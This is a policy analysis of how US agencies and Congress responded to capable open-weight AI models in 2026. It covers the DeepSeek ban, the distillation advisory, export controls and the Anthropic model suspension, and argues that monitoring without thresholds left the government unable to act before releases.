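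DHS's main reason was that DeepSeek stores users' data in China, where the government has wide powers to obtain it. This is a strong argument against DeepSeek's own app and paid service. But the order also covers products that run the downloaded weights on an American contractor's own servers, where the argument does not apply because the prompts never reach DeepSeek. DHS also warned that the models themselves might contain malware, but the research it cited had found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which is separate from the weights.

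In its 2025 tests, CAISI had found DeepSeek V3.1 easy to hijack. That was a better reason, because the weakness is in the weights wherever someone runs them. DHS's reported reasons do not include this result, although the council may have considered it. CyberScoop points out that DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer named in the order, so agencies can still use Kimi, Qwen or GLM. If DHS was concerned about hijacking, it would have needed to compare all of these models.

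The order protects the government as a customer, but not a bank or hospital that a criminal attacks with a downloaded copy of the same model. Such attacks were closer to what NTIA had in mind.

### The joint advisory and the software clearinghouse

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly trained their own models on this output, a practice called distillation, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. To get around American companies' restrictions on Chinese users, they bought access through gray-market resellers known as "transfer stations" and shared premium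 subscriptions among teams of developers.

The advisory is addressed to companies that run closed models. The agencies want them to watch for suspicious accounts, subtly change the answers they give suspected copiers, and share information with each other. A provider could also secretly switch a suspected copier to a weaker model, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). One warning sign is an account that runs around the clock, but honest customers' automated agents do this too, so those customers could end up paying for deliberately worse answers.

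MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* quoted CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, as saying the campaigns "threaten to close the gap in advancements made by American companies". The agencies were protecting the American lead. Their evidence concerned how companies obtained training data and did not come from testing what people could do with the finished weights. The advice could still help with NTIA's problem, because if distillation helps Chinese developers catch up sooner, blocking it would give policymakers more time.

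Two details in the advisory need correcting or explaining. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. Moonshot's alleged sources include gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can run privately, and monitoring accounts would not detect distillation from a private copy. Neither detail disproves the broader accusation, but both are reasons to want the underlying evidence.

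The White House's clearinghouse for software flaws is closer to the downstream measures NTIA described. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administration announced it on 14 July as Gold Eagle, to coordinate work on security problems that AI discovers. Once a company repairs a flaw, attackers can no longer exploit it on that system, whether they use an open or a closed model. Trump had ordered the clearinghouse in June, after Anthropic announced what its closed Mythos Preview could do, so it was a response more to a closed model than to CAISI's tests of open-weight ones.

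### Twelve recommendations from the House

The two House committees that studied companies' use of Chinese models made 12 recommendations on 20 November 2026. They cover building an American alternative, finding out which models are in use, strengthening defenses, punishing illicit distillation, and setting lasting rules with allies.

Government testing had some influence in Congress. In their foreword, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee cite NIST's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. They also cite Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview, and say that anyone can strip out the model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They conclude that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. CAISI's estimate for GLM-5.3 supports that conclusion, but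 Barry's estimate of a longer lag does not.

The proposed restrictions depend on a model's country of origin, however. The committees want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop recipients from spending federal cybersecurity grants on them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The ban would apply to a Chinese model even if it passed every test, but not to an American model as dangerous as GLM-5.3. The chairmen had been somewhat more selective in July, when they called for "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications" in a letter to DoorDash released by the House Committee on Homeland Security.

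The AI bill of materials, a list of the models inside a product, is the recommendation that would help most with monitoring. Agencies could use it to find the DeepSeek-based tools they are already required to remove. If CAISI later discovered a serious weakness in any open-weight model, Chinese or American, a hospital or power company could use the list to check whether it was affected.

The largest proposal is a national open-weight initiative that would combine public computing power, shared evaluation facilities and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training, Mint reported. Uren thinks this is the report's best idea, because American companies will keep choosing Chinese models until they have a good domestic alternative. The companies' accounts of cost and flexibility support him. But lawful access for training would amount to distillation with permission. If it worked, American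 open-weight models would catch up with closed ones sooner, and the government would have less time to prepare for what the public could download. The shared facilities could offset some of this risk if the initiative used them to test models before publishing their weights.

None of the recommendations is binding. The administration could carry out one of them without Congress by using the 2018 supply-chain law against other Chinese developers, as it did against DeepSeek. The rest may depend on a new Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so the two Republican chairmen will lose their posts in January. Congress may keep working on the subject after that, since both parties backed the first DeepSeek bill.

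### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, H.R. 10152, on 27 August 2026. The bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to support the adoption and use of American open models, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026). It would also require the department to publish a comparison of foreign adversaries' models with "qualified American open models," covering their adoption, cost, capabilities and performance, according to his office's *Rep. Gabe Evans Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy Commerce*.

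The bill would also require regular public announcements about the risks of using foreign adversaries' models. *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls this a double standard. The newspaper has an obvious interest, but the bill as described would have Commerce announce the risks of Chinese models and promote American ones, even though a criminal can misuse either.

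Even so, the comparison would fill a gap left by CAISI's published evaluations of Chinese models. For the first time, the law would require Commerce to report on how well American open models perform and how many people use them. But the department would be judging the same models it promotes, and its officials might not welcome a finding that one of them was dangerous.

The Energy and Commerce Committee took up the bill with eleven others on 1 September (Legis1, 2026). Evans' office announced that the committee had passed it, and Global Times also reported that it advanced that day. PolicySoup still lists it as referred to committee, probably because the site had not updated its entry. The full House does not appear to have voted on the bill by early December. Unless both chambers pass it, it will expire with this Congress on 3 January 2027.

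Other AI bills moved no faster. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven bills from a separate bipartisan package had cleared the House Science Committee in July, but that none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government acted much faster against two closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export license to give any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality at login, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Commerce imposed a license requirement that Anthropic could comply with only by shutting the models down, though news reports often describe this as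 the government taking them off the market.

Accounts of when the suspension ended differ by about a day. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) wrote in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Commerce fully rescinded the controls at the end of June. According to the following month's roundup, the administration lifted them just as the June edition came out on 1 July. The suspension lasted 18 days if counted from 12 June to 30 June. Commerce said it "reserves the right to reevaluate" the decision.

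The directive's legal basis was export control law. Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed ten days earlier, set up only a voluntary review. American export rules already treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which helps explain why the directive covered people in the United States. The dispute was over treating the use of a hosted model as an export. When a customer in London asks Fable 5 a question, the customer receives an answer, but the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis, and Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company, sued.

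Commerce had published no risk threshold that Anthropic could have used to predict when such an order would come. But the case shows that the government can act within a day when one American company controls a model. The administration also asked OpenAI that month to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett.

The same directive would not have worked on published weights. Anthropic could switch its models off because customers were using its servers. An order to the developer of an open-weight model could stop new downloads but not recall existing copies. American export rules also generally exclude software and technology already published without restriction. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July 2026, would have the same limitation. Its sponsors want developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down, which is impossible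 once other people hold the weights.

Commerce could try to require American companies to get a license before publishing a model. This would let it act before the model was released, but a company could challenge the requirement under the First Amendment. A Chinese company publishing from China could ignore it.

### What export controls can still reach

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if the government applies them at the right points. One such point is computing power, because developers need advanced chips to train new models. Mint reported that in November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced an interim rule to stop Chinese companies from remotely using AI chips in data centers abroad. Such a rule could slow future releases, but users can still run a published model on any suitable computer they already have.

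Another option is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive American technology. Officials signaled in July that they would add Chinese companies to the list over distillation, according to Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*. A House bill from April would have the government identify companies that copy American models through distillation and consider sanctions against them, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

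Z.ai's case suggests that putting a company on the Entity List has limited effect on what it publishes. The House chairmen note that Z.ai, which they call Zhipu, is on the list, and it still produced GLM-5.3. The listing restricts what the company can buy from Americans, which may have made the work slower or more expensive, but it doesn't restrict what the company puts on the Internet.

As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that any U.S. action has prevented or delayed the release of an open-weight model. Z.ai made its own decision to delay GLM-5.3, and Moonshot published Kimi K3 despite the government's test results. American developers face no federal review before publishing weights, because the August 2026 framework reportedly exempts them. A company could have dropped a release after talking privately with officials, and outsiders might never hear of it.

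The June suspension may also have had an indirect effect. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI alleged that Moonshot had used a significant amount of Fable 5's output to train Kimi K3. If so, the suspension would have cut off Moonshot's supply for 18 of the 34 days before Kimi K3's launch on 16 July. It is impossible to tell whether this delayed the launch.

China's government may be better placed than Washington to stop the next release. Lawfare reported in July that Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI that would include open-weight models. It could order Moonshot or Z.ai to keep new weights private, which Washington cannot do. Neither government could recall the models those companies have already published.

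## What the record shows about waiting for evidence

In 2024 NTIA advised the government to leave open-weight models unrestricted and to monitor them closely. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, welcomed both halves of that advice. Its senior policy counsel, Nick Garcia, said that concrete evidence did not support many of the arguments for restricting weights, and that he was glad NTIA wanted the government to get better at monitoring and responding. The case for combining the two has four premises:

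- Restricting weights is costly.
- The evidence of added risk is too thin to justify that cost.
- Open weights help researchers produce the missing evidence.
- If the evidence changes, the government can act in time.

High costs, limited evidence and the research value of openness are all reasons to postpone a restriction, but postponing is safe only if the government can still act in time. NTIA's *Recommendations* presented monitoring as a way to preserve the option of restricting some future models. The government loses that option for any particular model on the day the developer publishes the weights.

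### The cost of restricting weights

The United States has never restricted the publication of weights, so nobody has measured what a restriction would cost. Most estimates come from companies that would bear the cost. In July 2026, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, some officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Harry Godfrey, who runs the Little Tech Association, a startup group, told Bloomberg Television that a ban on open models would be "an existential threat to hundreds of companies", according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). Godfrey was speaking for those companies, but he was probably right that a sudden ban would hurt them. Airbnb and the other companies that Congress questioned had chosen Chinese models because the models were cheap and easy to modify.

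A short delay for testing would cost much less than taking away models that companies already use. Z.ai announced its own two-week delay before publishing GLM-5.3. The high cost of restriction is therefore a strong argument against a ban but a weak one against testing a model for a few weeks before release.

### Whether the evidence is still thin

NTIA was right in 2024 that there was little evidence of added risk. By the autumn of 2026 there was much more evidence of added risk from cyberattacks, because several independent groups had found GLM-5.3 better at them than earlier open-weight models. These tests measured the model's abilities but did not establish how much an attacker gains from having the weights, and the person who broke into South Korean banks apparently used closed models as well.

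Public evidence on biological and chemical weapons is still thin, partly because CAISI has published so few tests. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn that a government that relies only on existing evidence will neglect harms that are hard to measure. A lack of past accidents can also mislead. They point out that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that this record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. Similarly, if nobody has yet used an open-weight model to make a pathogen, that is little evidence about whether someone could do so with the next model.

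### Whether openness produces evidence

This premise has held up well. CAISI, Anthropic, the security company Irregular and Japan's AI Safety Institute all published tests of GLM-5.3 within about nine weeks of the date Z.ai had set for publishing its weights. They could disagree about the model's abilities and check each other's results. Outsiders need the developer's help to study a closed model in the same depth.

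But most of this evidence came after the release, when others were also working on the weights. Kumari reports that several developers published modified versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch. Openness also produces much better evidence about what a model can do than about who is using it.

### Whether the government could act in time

The spring and summer of 2026 were a good test of waiting for evidence. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April was the kind of early warning NTIA had wanted from closed models. President Trump ordered a review procedure on 2 June, officials finished it by 1 August, and Z.ai's weights were due about four weeks later.

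To act before a release, the government needs

lag between closed and open models > time to test + time to decide + time to carry out the decision.

CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American models in cyber ability. It published that assessment almost five weeks after Z.ai announced the model, though a narrower test of Kimi K3 took only a week. If testing takes five weeks, about 12 weeks of the four-month gap remain for everything else. The government took nearly four months just to write a procedure, and then reportedly exempted open-weight models from it. Twelve weeks might have been enough if the government had already had a procedure and a threshold in April.

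Acting faster, though, would not have given the US government the power over Z.ai that it had over Anthropic. In June, the Commerce Department's license requirement led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to a video caption in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026).

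Officials may have meant to return to open-weight models later. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua based on the *Wall Street Journal*, says that models exempt at first might have to be reviewed if they make a breakthrough in capability. This would work if the developer reported the breakthrough before publishing the weights, but officials who learned of it from the published model could no longer withhold it.

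The government and companies had more success preparing defenses. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview through a program called Project Glasswing, and Kumari reports Anthropic's claim that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Repairs made before August left fewer flaws for users of GLM-5.3 to exploit. The White House announced its own clearinghouse for software flaws in July. But the early access depended on a company's decision to hold back its product, and some hospitals and water companies may not install the repairs.

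NTIA's 2024 decision not to recommend restrictions was sound given the evidence it had. The government did not make the preparations that would have kept waiting safe. By 2026 it could help defenders before an open-weight model caught up, but it had no working way to stop or delay such a model's release.

### What a government should do while it waits

In 2024 and 2025, researchers argued about how much evidence a government needs before it regulates AI. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Bommasani and 16 co-authors called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily. Casper and colleagues summarize the paper's four milestones as a classification of risks, research on the marginal risk of each, a classification of possible policies, and a blueprint matching policies to conditions in society.

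Casper and colleagues agree with the goals but find them "unworkably vague", because nobody could tell when a government had met them. They also object that the article did not list the industry ties of five of its authors. Readers should know about those ties, but the proposals should be judged on their merits. NTIA's template answers the charge of vagueness well, because anyone could check whether the blueprint existed by looking for a written risk, indicator, threshold and response. The United States did some of the research that Bommasani and colleagues wanted, through CAISI's tests, but published no such blueprint for open-weight models.

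Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while a rule requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They argue that limited evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because process rules produce evidence.

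The paper lists 15 process measures and compares seven jurisdictions against them as of February 2025. The United States had one in place and had partly proposed two others. The table shows the measures that matter most for monitoring.

| Measure | United States in February 2025 | United States in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government institute for AI risks | In place | In place as CAISI, without a statute |
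| Registration of frontier models | Partly proposed | Proposal lapsed |
| Reports on computing power | Partly proposed | Proposal lapsed |
| Developers' risk assessments | Absent | No general federal requirement; California requires some disclosure |
| Independent risk assessments | Absent | Voluntary outside audits under the White House Accord |
| Reports on use after release | Absent | No general federal requirement |
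| Incident reports | Absent | No general federal requirement; California requires them, and New York will from January 2027 |

By this standard, the federal government waited but did not require the information it needed to make waiting useful. The states did more, though they have no laboratories like those of the nuclear agency or the NSA.

Critics say that process rules would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that the rules would be much less of a burden than a ban, and that the largest companies have already promised to do much of the required work. This reply is less convincing for a small company or a nonprofit such as the Allen Institute for AI, unless the rules apply only to the most capable models.

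Another objection is that reporting requirements lead to tighter controls later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers. The worry is more reasonable than they allow, because companies felt pressure to join even a voluntary review under the 2026 framework. A law could reduce that pressure by specifying which findings let officials delay a release and how a company can appeal.

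Their list also fits open-weight models imperfectly, because a developer can't report how people use a model on private computers or shut down copies it doesn't control. Casper and colleagues defend using computing power to decide who must register, arguing that a poor threshold would only make some companies fill in unnecessary forms. But a threshold can also miss a capable model such as Llama 3.1 405B, which fell below the line in the proposed federal reporting rule. Registration would therefore need a test of capability as well as a computing-power threshold.

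### Why parts of the program are missing

The thresholds, and a duty to act on them, may be missing for four reasons: NTIA's report was not binding, the Trump administration wanted open models to spread, thresholds are technically hard to set, and the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so American licensing does not apply to them.

President Biden's last months in office partly control for the effects of Trump's policy and Chinese dominance of open-weight models, since neither can explain what Biden's officials left undone. Biden had 174 days left in office after the report's publication. His administration had commissioned the report, and for most of that time an American company, Meta, published some of the most capable open-weight models.

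Officials assigned the testing of models, set up an interagency taskforce, drafted guidance for developers and wrote an export threshold for closed models. In the public documents, no one was assigned to write thresholds for open-weight models or measure how far they trailed closed ones. These omissions began before Trump took office. The comparison is only partial because the period was short, at 174 days, and included the presidential election, and because officials may have had unpublished plans.

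Setting thresholds was difficult. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes NTIA's view that a model's marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult" to quantify even with a perfect forecast of its performance. Two years later, officials went ahead with the new framework even though they still had not settled which closed models it covered. A cyber test that works on a closed model generally works on an open-weight one too, so this difficulty does not explain why they exempted only open-weight models.

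Because of Chinese dominance, an American licensing rule would not have stopped Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. But that dominance doesn't explain why American open-weight models are also exempt, or why the government hasn't published a threshold for warning hospitals and banks, which it could do without any power over Moonshot or Z.ai.

The wish to promote open models fits the exemption better. The AI Action Plan supported their spread, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross praised American open-source AI the week officials presented the framework. The administration still tested open-weight models. CAISI has published six evaluations of them, all during Trump's term and all of Chinese models. The administration seems to have wanted to promote American open models and scrutinize Chinese ones.

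The report's lack of legal force fits the record under both presidents. Agencies generally carried out the tasks a president assigned them, and no public order assigned the monitoring tasks that went undone. This doesn't explain why neither president issued such an order. On current evidence, it is most likely that NTIA's lack of authority allowed those tasks to go undone under Biden and that the policy of promoting open models kept them undone in 2026.

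| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The report bound nobody | Agency records in which staff wanted to write thresholds but had no instruction or money to do so |
| The administration wanted open models to spread | An early draft of the 2026 framework that covered open-weight models, with a record of officials removing them to encourage adoption |
| Thresholds are hard to set | Drafts that agencies tested and rejected as unreliable |
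| The leading developers are Chinese | A decision to review American open-weight models once one of them matched the leaders |

The clearest test may come if an American company prepares to publish an open-weight model as capable as the closed ones under review. Officials would be technically able to evaluate the model and would have legal authority over its developer. If they still exempted it, the best explanation would be the policy of promoting open models.

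### Testing and defense without a mandate

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the public campaign against restrictions. In July 2026 he circulated Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, whose signatories included Microsoft, Meta, the model-hosting company Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. The letter compared open-weight models to open-source software, which now supports most of the Internet and critical work in the military and federal agencies.

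The signatories argued that open models are safer because researchers everywhere can inspect the weights and find weaknesses, while closed models create "single points of failure", according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Debut X Post Takes On Washington's Chinese AI*. In the text published by Microsoft, they wanted the government to address unlawful copying of closed models with targeted legal and commercial measures and avoid sweeping restrictions.

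The comparison with software is imperfect because nobody can read billions of weights to find and repair a mistake, as programmers often can with source code. A corrected version also does not replace the copies people already have. According to Shepard and Eastland in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*, Anthropic's chief executive declined to sign the letter partly because he disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. Supporters of the letter can fairly answer that researchers still learn things from open weights that a company would not let them test on a closed model, and that a small security team can run an open-weight model without asking anyone for access.

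Nvidia could sell more chips if open models were more widely used, as Shepard (2026) notes in Fortune. But Nvidia also sells chips to developers of closed models, and Huang says the world needs both kinds. OpenAI, whose main products are closed, later backed the letter, according to Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026). Nvidia's commercial interest is a reason to check Huang's claims, and the research on GLM-5.3 supports at least his claim about outside testing.

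Cairncross, like Huang, supports open models, and he wants companies and the government to exchange information under a flexible arrangement instead of formal regulation. But the company with the most worrying model may decline to take part.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed something in between, according to The Straits Times: an independent body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers help police their own industry. Such a body could update its tests faster than Congress can change a law. It would also give companies a large say in reviews of their own products, so it would need independent members, including some from the smaller organizations that publish open weights.

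### Mandatory review of open and closed models

Amodei wants the government to require safety tests before the release of any model, open or closed. Some critics accused him of seeking a ban on open-weight models, but in *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) denies that Anthropic ever advocated one. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He objects to those with dangerous capabilities because developers have difficulty applying safeguards to them or monitoring their use. Shepard and Eastland report that Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, also called in July for mandatory testing of the most advanced models.

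David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of lobbying to hold back Chinese competitors. Amodei denies it. The test he proposes would also apply to Anthropic's products, although a large company can more easily afford a review than a small one. Congress could limit that advantage by paying for the tests, exempting models clearly below the level of concern, and giving officials a firm deadline.

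A harder objection is that Moonshot and Z.ai could ignore an American testing rule. Amodei would also tighten controls on advanced chips and act against companies that copy American models, which might slow Chinese developers. These measures address what he calls his primary concern, that authoritarian governments will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. He acknowledges that this danger does not depend on whether the weights are open.

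Mandatory testing would therefore give limited protection against Chinese open-weight models, but it would cover Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and other American publishers, whose models are currently exempt even from voluntary review. Congress could also require American hosting companies to wait for a test before offering a powerful foreign model. Criminals could still download the weights elsewhere, but the model would be less convenient to use. Congress would have to decide what happens when a model fails, because a mandatory test without consequences would leave the government in the position it was in with Kimi K3.

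### Dependence on Chinese models

The larger worry for the Republican chairmen of the two House committees that investigated Chinese models is that American companies will come to depend on a rival country's technology. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Williams (2026) similarly warns that the American strategy of focusing on frontier models may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Companies that build on Qwen or Kimi today may find it expensive to switch later, whether or not anyone misuses the models.

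This position has a drawback. The obvious remedy, publishing better American open-weight models, would give everyone more powerful tools, including criminals. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, tries to address both problems in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. American AI companies want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. The institute proposes granting it to companies that publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. Developers could then plan around American releases, which are now irregular.

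The evaluation is a safeguard, and it is closer to NTIA's program than the current exemption is. But the institute admits that the range of suitable models is narrow. They have to be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and of little use to anyone trying to copy a company's best work. GLM-5.3 narrows the range further, because an American model that matched it at programming might also come close to it at writing exploits, a skill that overlaps with programming.

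Supporters could reply, using NTIA's own idea of marginal risk, that once anyone can download GLM-5.3, an equally dangerous American model adds little risk. That argument is sound if the American model is no more capable than the Chinese one and has no new abilities. But if Washington relied on it for every release, the most permissive foreign developer would in effect set the American safety standard. To avoid that, an evaluator would have to look for abilities that no published model has, and the government would have to be willing to hold back a model that had them.
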